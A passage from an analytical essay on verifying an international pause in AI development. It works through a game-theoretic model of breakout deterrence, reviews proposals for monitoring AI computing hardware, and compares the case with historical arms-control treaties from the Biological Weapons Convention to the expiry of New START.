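Monitoring costs each country 27m, or 0.86 at this rate. A country will pay at most 1.5, which is what it gains from mutual restraint compared with mutual racing, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. An agreement is possible only if both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout:

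0.383/w ≤ 0.0556.

The response window must therefore last at least 6.89 months.

In this example, countries could not catch most breakouts even if each spent the entire 1.5 on monitoring. A breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed 51% of the time, and reducing that to 10% would require each country to spend about 5.2.

Gan points out that mutual racing remains an equilibrium alongside mutual restraint, so monitoring turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a trust dilemma. At the lowest rate that deters cheating, a country still needs complete trust in its rival to restrain itself. If m were 0.045, it should restrain itself when it is more than about 52% sure that its rival will, but monitoring would then use up 1.2 of the 1.5 that the country gains from the agreement.

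### Why the response window shrinks

Countries would probably keep building data centres during a pause, since customers would still want to use existing AI. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. In his model, quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research, so the pace at which a country could do research doubles every year. The follower stays just as far behind during the pause, but the later it starts a secret project, the less time it needs to catch up.

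| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Lowest m that deters | Cost of monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the window falls to 6.89 months. After that, no level of monitoring both deters a breakout and leaves the countries better off than racing. By month 24, for example, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing.

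A treaty with a fixed standard for detection could therefore become unsafe without either side changing its behaviour. A system that takes ten months to discover a breakout is fast enough at the beginning of the pause but too slow a year later, because by then the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up. Gan suggests that a long agreement could tighten its standard over time or end the pause earlier.

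The last workable month is sensitive to the other assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never works |
| The injured side takes one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| The injured side takes two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
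| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement works until too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader is due to restart. Each month of delay in responding to cheating shortens the agreement by about four months.

Shared safety research makes restraint more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. He applies the same proportional cut to the assumed 10% risk, which raises the payoff from mutual restraint to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. The agreement lasts longer if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%.

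Rivals that are more alike have less time to detect cheating. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would not depend on absorbing the leader's discoveries. In that case, no agreement could start at the original cost of monitoring, but one could at half that cost. Gan also assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window shrinks as computing power grows, the last workable month could fall from 18.9 to 12.4.

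None of these dates is a forecast. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides his values for survival and control, and his cost of monitoring is also illustrative. Even at the start, that cost takes up 57% of each country's gain from the agreement, and it covers only resources, not the secrets that inspection might expose. Gan also assumes that every discovery of cheating is accurate and public, and he does not model a series of renewals, which might make restraint easier to sustain.

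The most questionable assumption may be that a breakout succeeds as soon as the follower overtakes the leader's frozen technology. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits for the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6, because it has far more capacity for research. If only the final result mattered, this breakout would fail even if nobody detected it. The response window therefore matters as much as Gan's game implies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it as a weapon.

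### Checking declared computers

The discovery rate in Gan's model has to come from actual inspections. Most proposals for checking an AI agreement focus on computing power. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the main reasons: the most capable AI needs enormous amounts of it, large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and chips are harder to copy than files.

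*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that countries use their declared computers as they say they do, and that they have no large undeclared ones. The table compares the main verification methods, drawing on that paper and on the *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt the development of more powerful AI.

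| Method | What it can detect | Readiness in 2026 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in declared data centres | Missing or altered chips | Usable now if states admit inspectors | Undeclared chips, and how anyone uses the declared ones |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that have left their declared site | Needs better protection against tampering | Chips whose secret keys an attacker has copied |
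| Auditing records of what chips did | Forbidden training on declared chips | At the pilot stage | Very small violations, and anything on undeclared chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Usable now | A small and loyal team |
| Suppliers' records, satellite images and power data | Hidden data centres | Usable now | Small or scattered sites |
| Chips that enforce rules | Attempts at forbidden work, which they block | Not ready for use between hostile states | Flaws in the locks, and older chips without them |

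Counting chips is the simplest method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors could immediately start using visits and security cameras to check that declared chips stay in their data centres. But a complete count does not reveal whether the chips are running finished AI systems or training new ones.

Inspectors could look for signs of training from outside the computers. Large training runs need chips to exchange huge amounts of data, and they use power differently from systems that serve customers. MIRI suggests giving inspectors sample workloads so they can learn to recognise harmless patterns. An agreement could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would slow large training runs. Cheaters would respond by disguising these signals or by spreading the work across many small data centres.

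Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a more exact check. Devices called network taps would record the traffic between a data centre's computers and compute a hash of each record, a short code that no longer matches the record if anyone alters it. The inspecting country would receive only the hashes. Later it would pick some at random, and the data centre's owner would have to feed the original records into an isolated computer system. That system would repeat the work and report only whether the owner had kept the rules.

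Random checks suit this task because a cheater has to avoid discovery every time. If inspectors rerun one workload in every million, a cheater that runs a million forbidden workloads has a 63% chance of having at least one checked, but a cheater that runs only 10,000 has a 1% chance. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large training run than a few dangerous uses of an existing system.

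A record that fails the check does not prove cheating. Cankaya notes that a cosmic ray can change a bit in a computer's memory, and that checking software can make mistakes. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every error as a violation, but cheaters will blame faulty equipment if inspectors accept every excuse. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a clear finding. But the investigation would use up part of the response window. In Gan's example, a one-month inquiry before the injured side restarts would, like a one-month delay, end the agreement four months sooner.

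Cankaya's proposal is a working draft, and he invites specialists to find its faults. He thinks builders could make the system from existing components and add it to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots that are already testing some of the parts. In one, Amodo, an engineering firm, uses network taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In the other, a project by the start-up Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring systems on servers with H100 chips and publishes the failures as well as the successes. These pilots can expose flaws, but they are much smaller than a data centre, and a hostile state could spend years looking for weaknesses.

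MIRI also considers agreements that require countries to test each other's AI models. A country could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, so inspectors would need proof that the tested model is the one in use. Secure areas built into existing chips could provide some evidence, but they might not be secure against a powerful state. Even with such proof, MIRI argues, the tests are not good enough, because AI's abilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

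### Sending people instead

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments do not need to wait for any of this technology. The United States and China could send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies to work beside employees, question them, and read the company's messages, code and records of computer use. According to AI Frontiers, most of this would be easy to arrange because companies already keep detailed logs of experiments and often record what their employees type. The inspectors could also check compliance with rules that are hard to monitor through hardware, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research without human direction.

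The proposal gives up secrecy to gain speed. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already leaking through employees who change jobs, published research and espionage. This is reasonable for trade secrets but weaker for military work. If inspectors helped a follower learn faster, they would also shorten the leader's response window, because the follower would catch up sooner. Gan estimates that halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's discoveries would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

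Governments could also use methods that depend on people without giving inspectors such broad access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, of which three depend on people (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence) and three are technical (security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors that measure signals such as power use). According to the paper, a state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them. The human layers need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

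Several weak detection methods together may be enough to deter cheating. If three independent methods each had a 15% chance of revealing a breakout within the response window, there would be a 39% chance that at least one succeeded, which is more than the 32% needed in Gan's example. But methods that look independent may fail together. If a government can hide a project from its own staff, for instance, interviews and whistleblowers will both miss it.

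Cheating must be detected faster as the pause goes on. At the start of Gan's pause, a whistleblower programme could deter a breakout by itself if it would reveal one after 31 months on average. By month 24, the average would have to fall to 15 months.

### The chips nobody declares

Even perfect checks on declared chips would miss a secret data centre. Rodriguez and Cox report in a summary of Plan A that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. They estimate that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If these estimates are right, Gan's assumption that monitoring takes more than half of the gain from an agreement may be much too pessimistic, at least before counting the risk to the countries' secrets.

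The remaining 1% could still be a lot. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate that a secret project could have the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, before accounting for the chance of discovery. According to AI Frontiers, inspectors could limit this problem by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with declared stocks, because so few companies make advanced chips. Chips that a country had hidden before the agreement began would be harder to trace than chips made afterward.

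How fast the response window shrinks also depends on where a cheater gets its chips. In Gan's model, a secret project benefits from growth in the country's entire stock of computing power. If inspectors can keep declared chips out of secret projects, only the hidden chips matter, and if that hidden stock did not grow, the catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause. According to another comment in the same discussion, Plan A expands declared computing power but restricts research on better algorithms because algorithms, unlike chips, can spread to secret projects. Growth in computing power therefore shortens the window if a cheater can secretly use declared chips, but can help law-abiding projects stay ahead if it cannot.

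Better algorithms are harder to contain than chips, and they let developers train the same system with fewer chips. A hidden stock of chips that is harmless today could therefore be dangerous in a few years. A fixed limit on computing power would become less protective every year, even if every country obeyed it and chip production stopped. MIRI expects that states would have to revise their definition of which chips need monitoring as algorithms improve.

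### When locks hold back the wrong side

Chips could also enforce an agreement themselves. In *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips with an extra, secure processor. It could confirm what the chip had done or block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size that had not passed safety checks. The processor would accept new rules only if all or most member states had signed the update.

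Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement built on such locks probably gives a defector a bigger head start than one that only reports violations, even though locks prevent a government from suddenly deciding to break the agreement. If chips only report what they do, the injured side can resume its own work as soon as it learns of a breach. With locks, a country that has secretly found a way around them can race while its rivals are still trying to free their own chips. A single software flaw might unlock a very large number of chips at once. The cheater could also refuse to sign any change to the rules, which would keep its rivals' chips locked.

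The time a country needs to unlock its chips is part of its restart time. By Gan's numbers, if it needed two months, the agreement would stop working after month 10.9, and if it needed more than about 5.1 months, the agreement could not work even at the start. Locks that were very hard to break might make up for this by preventing most breakouts, but Gan's model does not include that benefit.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate how large a head start an agreement can tolerate. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the first country to defect wins with probability h when no catastrophe occurs, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × h. This is less than the value of keeping the agreement if h is below 74%. If winning were worth 2, the limit would fall to 56%, so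 even a small advantage could make cheating worthwhile. They acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes defection look less attractive than it might be.

In the model, a high enough risk of catastrophe would also deter cheating, however large the head start. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1 divided by the value of winning, or 67% when winning is worth 1.5. By their inequality, it should be 1 minus that fraction, or 33%. The lower threshold makes agreements look more stable than they do in the paper. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that such a threshold exists in reality, because a country certain to win could use its lead to proceed more carefully.

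They see more reason to prefer locks in two situations. The first is when even a brief violation could be decisive, so that any response would come too late. With monitoring close to real time, a cheater would have to finish within hours, which they consider implausible at present. The second is when an agreement collapses. Without locks, both countries would have large numbers of chips ready for a sudden and dangerous race, which locks might slow down.

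Locks could also help with missing chips. A government might move some of its chips to a secret site and claim to have lost them. If locks disabled any chip whose licence was not regularly renewed, other countries could insist that the missing chips' licences be left to expire. This would not affect older chips without locks, which could remain useful for years.

Aarne and Petrie do not think existing commercial security features are strong enough for an agreement between rival powers, because manufacturers rush new chips to market and do not design them to resist a hostile state. They expect countries may have to design new protections together and monitor the factories that make them. For a near-term agreement, Cankaya rules out any system that depends on new chips, because developing them takes years and nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden sabotage.

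## What past agreements on dual-use technology show

Nobody has yet tried a verified pause in AI, but rival governments have limited other dangerous technologies for more than a century, sometimes with inspectors and sometimes on trust. Their experience gives some indication of whether cheating is as tempting, and retaliation as useful, as they are in the models.

The agreements that survive are a biased sample, though. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996 that governments tend to sign agreements they expect to keep easily, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that treaties require little. Agreements that would require real sacrifice often fail in negotiation, as the proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons did. Undetected breaches also make the rate of compliance look higher than it is.

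Perkovich, in *No Losers*, recalls Cold War critics' complaint that governments can agree on arms control only when relations are too good for them to need it. He replies that restraint can also improve relations. In January 1967 President Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that if both countries built missile defences and more missiles to defeat them, both would face "colossal costs" and be little safer. The letter started the talks that led to the first limits on long-range missiles and missile defences in 1972. The United States was still fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam at the time, so good relations can't have been the only cause of the agreement.

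### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It permits work on dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, so compliance depends as much on the purpose of a laboratory's work as on its equipment. The convention has no inspectors to check either. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

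The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines, and at its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, but experts disagreed for years about whether the meat was the cause. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

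The Soviet Union and Russia faced few consequences after their biological weapons program was discovered. Britain and the United States pressed them in private and eventually visited some civilian sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to them. Neither Britain nor the United States went back to making biological weapons, which would have been the equivalent of retaliation in the repeated game.

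The Soviet Union had little reason to give up biological weapons. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviets to do the same. His government considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and worried that they would give poorer states a cheap way to kill on a large scale. The United States therefore preferred restraint even if its rival raced (S > P), so a threat to restart its program would not have been credible. The Soviet Union raced, as the other side does in the model where one side binds itself unconditionally, though the United States thought it had given up little.

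It is less clear that the Soviet Union was in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. If Soviet leaders believed the same, inspections in both countries might have removed one reason for the programme. But they may have encouraged the belief among their scientists to justify the work.

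Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheaters and would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. The concern about exposure was another instance of the transparency-security trade-off.

### A pause among scientists

Biologists were meanwhile publicly limiting their own research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape. The request had no legal force, but historians know of no laboratory that defied it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met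 at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, but to keep postponing the riskiest ones. The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

A scientist who broke the pause would have gained almost nothing, because biologists earn recognition by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach to everyone in a small field. The pause lasted only seven months, and few people yet expected to make money from the technique. Many of those at Asilomar also worried that politicians would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. For these reasons, restraint may have been each laboratory's best choice as long as most others held back.

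The race to clone the gene for insulin soon increased the temptation to break the rules. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing with other groups, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The NIH certified the original carrier later that year, so the researchers had shown more impatience with a rule than willingness to take a serious risk.

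The pause also covered only open science. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar while their government was building a secret programme to use genetic engineering for weapons.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

Chemistry has the same dual-use problem as biology, since some ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas also go into pesticides, plastics and ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, nevertheless requires companies that make or use more than set amounts of certain chemicals to declare their plants and let inspectors in. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspected about 240 industrial sites a year.

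A company can protect its secrets by covering equipment or closing off an area if it addresses the inspectors' concerns another way. Inspectors can also set their instruments to show only whether a sample contains a listed chemical. This method resembles the missile sensor of 1987 and the cryptographic checks that Harack proposes for computing, and it has been used routinely in a large civilian industry.

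Inspectors succeeded most clearly with the weapons that states declared. They confirmed the destruction of all of these, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, ending with the last American stocks in July 2023.

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention worked much less well for weapons that states hid than for those they declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held the Syrian government responsible. That September the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody used a nerve agent in England against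 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Perkovich counts Russian assassinations with chemical weapons as breaches of the convention, and says that Russia did not fully comply with the Biological Weapons Convention either.

The convention does let any member look for hidden weapons by demanding a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years. An inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser, and the accused might have demanded one in return. If states expect that no one will demand an inspection, the right to do so does not deter them from hiding weapons.

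Violators did face some punishment. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian officials after the attack on Skripal. No member responded to the violations by announcing that it would make chemical weapons again. One reason, as with biological weapons, is that chemical weapons have little military value against troops with masks and protective suits. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, years before the convention existed.

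The chemical and biological weapons conventions are better evidence that companies can tolerate inspection than that inspection led countries to give up chemical weapons. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of huge stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the Soviet Union secretly built a stockpile after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. But governments negotiated the chemical convention as the Cold War was ending, when both superpowers wanted to get rid of old weapons, so inspection may not explain the difference.

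### Restraint by example

Rivals have sometimes held back without any treaty. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Americans and British stopped at the end of October, but the Soviet Union tested twice more in early November. President Eisenhower said these tests released the United States from its offer, but he kept to the pause anyway, like the players in Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's experiment who overlooked a first defection. The Soviet Union then stopped too.

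The moratorium lasted almost three years. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States detected the first test at once but was not ready to match it. It began testing underground within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet announcement. The delay weakened the threat of retaliation, as it does in models of repeated games.

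President Kennedy said in March 1962 that Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Inspectors at the test sites might have noticed the Soviet preparations. But the breach was public, and even without inspectors, a country that had kept its own tests ready could have responded much sooner. When Kennedy's government asked the Senate to approve the 1963 treaty banning all but underground tests, it promised to stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere.

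The moratorium also failed for reasons other than slow retaliation. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, although it did not do so then. France, an American ally, began testing in 1960, and by August 1961 the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin. They also had more reason to test. Both had finished large series of tests just before the pause and at first had little left to try, but by 1961 their laboratories had new designs to test.

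The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that one side could deliberately start such a process. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that a government announce a series of small concessions and carry them out on schedule, inviting its rival to respond without requiring it to. The government would keep enough weapons to defend itself, and would make larger concessions if the rival reciprocated. He called this "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. Unlike tit-for-tat, it has one side keep making concessions for a while even if the other doesn't respond, so it offers a way out when two sides are already retaliating against each other.

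In the original table, a state that restrains itself for one round while its rival races gets 0 instead of 1. If the rival then joins it in permanent restraint, the state gains 2 in every later round, worth 18 in all with a discount factor of 0.9. A single concession is worth making if its chance of success is above 1 in 18, or about 6%. If the rival would respond only after three concessions in a row, the chance would need to be above about 19%. Osgood's advice to start small makes sense because the state loses less when a concession fails, though a very small concession may also persuade nobody.

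In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. The United States and the Soviet Union had also come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous October, so it is hard to know how much Kennedy's announcement contributed to the treaty.

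The largest exchange of this kind came in the autumn of 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take all short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps. By common estimates the two sides withdrew as many as 17,000 weapons, with no treaty or inspections.

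These withdrawals lasted much longer than the test moratorium, but they are weaker evidence for reciprocity than they seem. Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe, so weapons meant for battlefields in Germany had lost their purpose. Bush also feared that a disintegrating Soviet Union might lose control of its warheads. Each government probably preferred to withdraw most of these weapons whatever the other did, as in the Harmony game. The other's announcement did make the withdrawal easier to justify at home.

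The lack of inspection caused trouble later. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia has about 1,800 short-range nuclear warheads, down from more than 10,000 in Soviet times. They have little confidence in the exact number because almost all the missiles, aircraft and other systems that could deliver these warheads can also carry conventional ones. The United States has accused Russia of not completing the withdrawals. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, called Russia's superiority in such weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticised the last treaty on long-range weapons for omitting them (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

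### Counting missiles and warheads

The superpowers accepted much more intrusive inspection for their larger missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned one class of missile, and two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I and New START, limited long-range weapons. The New START figures and START I limits come from the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

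| | INF | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
| Limits for each side | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 6,000 warheads; 1,600 missiles and bombers | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 20 at first, later 15 and then 10; none after 2001 | 28 | 18; none after early 2020 |
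| How it ended | The United States withdrew | It expired | It expired |

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846 by the middle of 1991. The treaty allowed each side 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, in addition to visits to watch the destruction. Each side also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories.

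START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so inspectors could estimate the total by counting missiles. Under New START, they counted the actual warheads. The United States and Russia exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice and check one missile of their choice. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Each missile had its own identifying number, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its main factory, so that American satellites could watch. buzb.uz's *New START expires* reports that the two sides carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged over 25,000 notifications in ten years.

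If a state had secretly added warheads to one in ten of its several hundred missiles, inspectors choosing only ten missiles at random each year would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year. That is about twice the chance of discovery needed in Gan's example. If the state had overloaded only one missile in fifty, the chance would have been 18%, but so few extra warheads would hardly have changed the military balance.

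These treaties are the best evidence that rivals can verify restraint in each other's most important weapons. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* attributes their success to narrow scope and strong verification. But the treaties coincided with the end of the Cold War, which would have reduced arsenals anyway. By the Nuclear Threat Initiative's count, the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Many of the warheads removed were short-range ones that no treaty covered.

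A treaty on one weapon can also increase competition in others. Perkovich notes that American presidents have usually had to win support for arms control from generals and senators by funding weapons that the treaty does not limit. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the government was using arms control talks to "sandbag the Congress" into higher military spending. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) adds that governments often negotiate to gain an advantage over a rival. A signed treaty therefore does not prove that both sides wanted mutual restraint.

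### Cheating and walking out

The Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where the treaty allowed such radars. The radar was impossible to hide, and American satellites spotted it in 1983, years before it could have been ready, which left the United States a long time to respond. Even so, the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar only in 1989, after six years of protest, when Gorbachev wanted better relations and new treaties.

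Russia's later breach of the INF Treaty was harder to detect. The treaty let each side test longer-range missiles from fixed launchers if it intended to base them at sea or in the air. According to American intelligence, Russia tested a new cruise missile, the 9M729, at long range from a fixed launcher and then at short range from a mobile one. Each test looked legal, but together they gave Russia a missile the treaty banned. Inspections had ended in 2001, but they might not have caught this breach anyway, because they covered only declared sites.

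The Obama administration accused Russia in 2014 of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and Russia denied it. The United States protested but kept to the treaty for five years, while Russia deployed its 9M729 missile. The United States withdrew in 2019 and, 16 days after the treaty ended, tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. Kristensen and colleagues report that images of debris confirmed in early 2026 that Russia had used the 9M729 in Ukraine.

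As Schelling had expected, the only punishment the victim could be sure of imposing was to end the agreement. That may not have hurt Russia much. China, which never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of the banned type. Russia had complained of this kind of imbalance for years, and American planners wanted such missiles to counter China's. By 2019 both governments may have preferred having the missiles to keeping the ban, in which case the game had changed from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Deadlock. Perkovich thinks that a state may cheat because the balance of forces has shifted against it since it signed, and that the two sides may have to adjust an agreement to save it.

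In his view, Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to leave them. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and later the nuclear agreement with Iran, although Russia and Iran were complying. Leaving was legal, as it would have been under New START, which allowed either side to withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Such a clause gives the other side a warning, which cheating does not, but it also means that even a formal treaty binds a government for only a few months at a time.

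### New START without inspectors

New START's inspections stopped before its limits ended. Both sides suspended visits in 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, objecting to American inspections of Russian nuclear sites during the war in Ukraine. The next month a senior diplomat said that Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States retaliated by withholding its own data but stayed within the limits, preserving the more valuable part of the agreement.

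Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. By January 2025 the State Department could no longer determine whether Russia was complying, according to its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). It was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Without inspectors, American intelligence could thus rule out a large breach but not a small one. A small breach hardly mattered militarily, but the doubt was politically useful to opponents of the treaty, some of whom had argued in Congress in 2023 that unenforceable agreements only weaken American security.

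In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after it ended. The United States had not formally answered when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a binding limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. It then rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This resembles the conditional promises that solve the dilemma in theory, but nothing binds Russia to keep it.

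If either side abandoned restraint, it could add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. The table combines estimates from the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* and from Kristensen and colleagues.

| Weapons | Warheads Russia could add | Warheads the United States could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Hundreds | Up to 800 | Hours to weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 200–300 | 400–500 | Months |
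| Land-based missiles | About 400 | Up to 400 | Probably years |

Both countries could therefore respond to a breakout, and submarines at sea would protect each of them from a surprise attack in the meantime. A state that broke out first would gain little before its rival caught up. This is probably a better explanation than trust for why Russia still appeared to be below the old limits in the spring of 2026, more than three years after it stopped reporting. But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if the United States began to expand its deployed forces.

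Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in outside estimates of Russia's forces to decline as the last official figures age. They also report that the United States, Britain and France have decided to increase their arsenals, partly in response to Russia's weapons programmes and nuclear threats. China is expanding its forces too, and its refusal to join talks gives the United States a reason to reject limits that bind only itself and Russia. When three states compete, one that promises to match a second may fall behind the third.

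Arms-control negotiations had not restarted by December 2026. In October Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no basis for resuming talks with the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026). A month later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. But Trump said that when he asked China to stop building weapons, China asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own, which he called "a hard thing".

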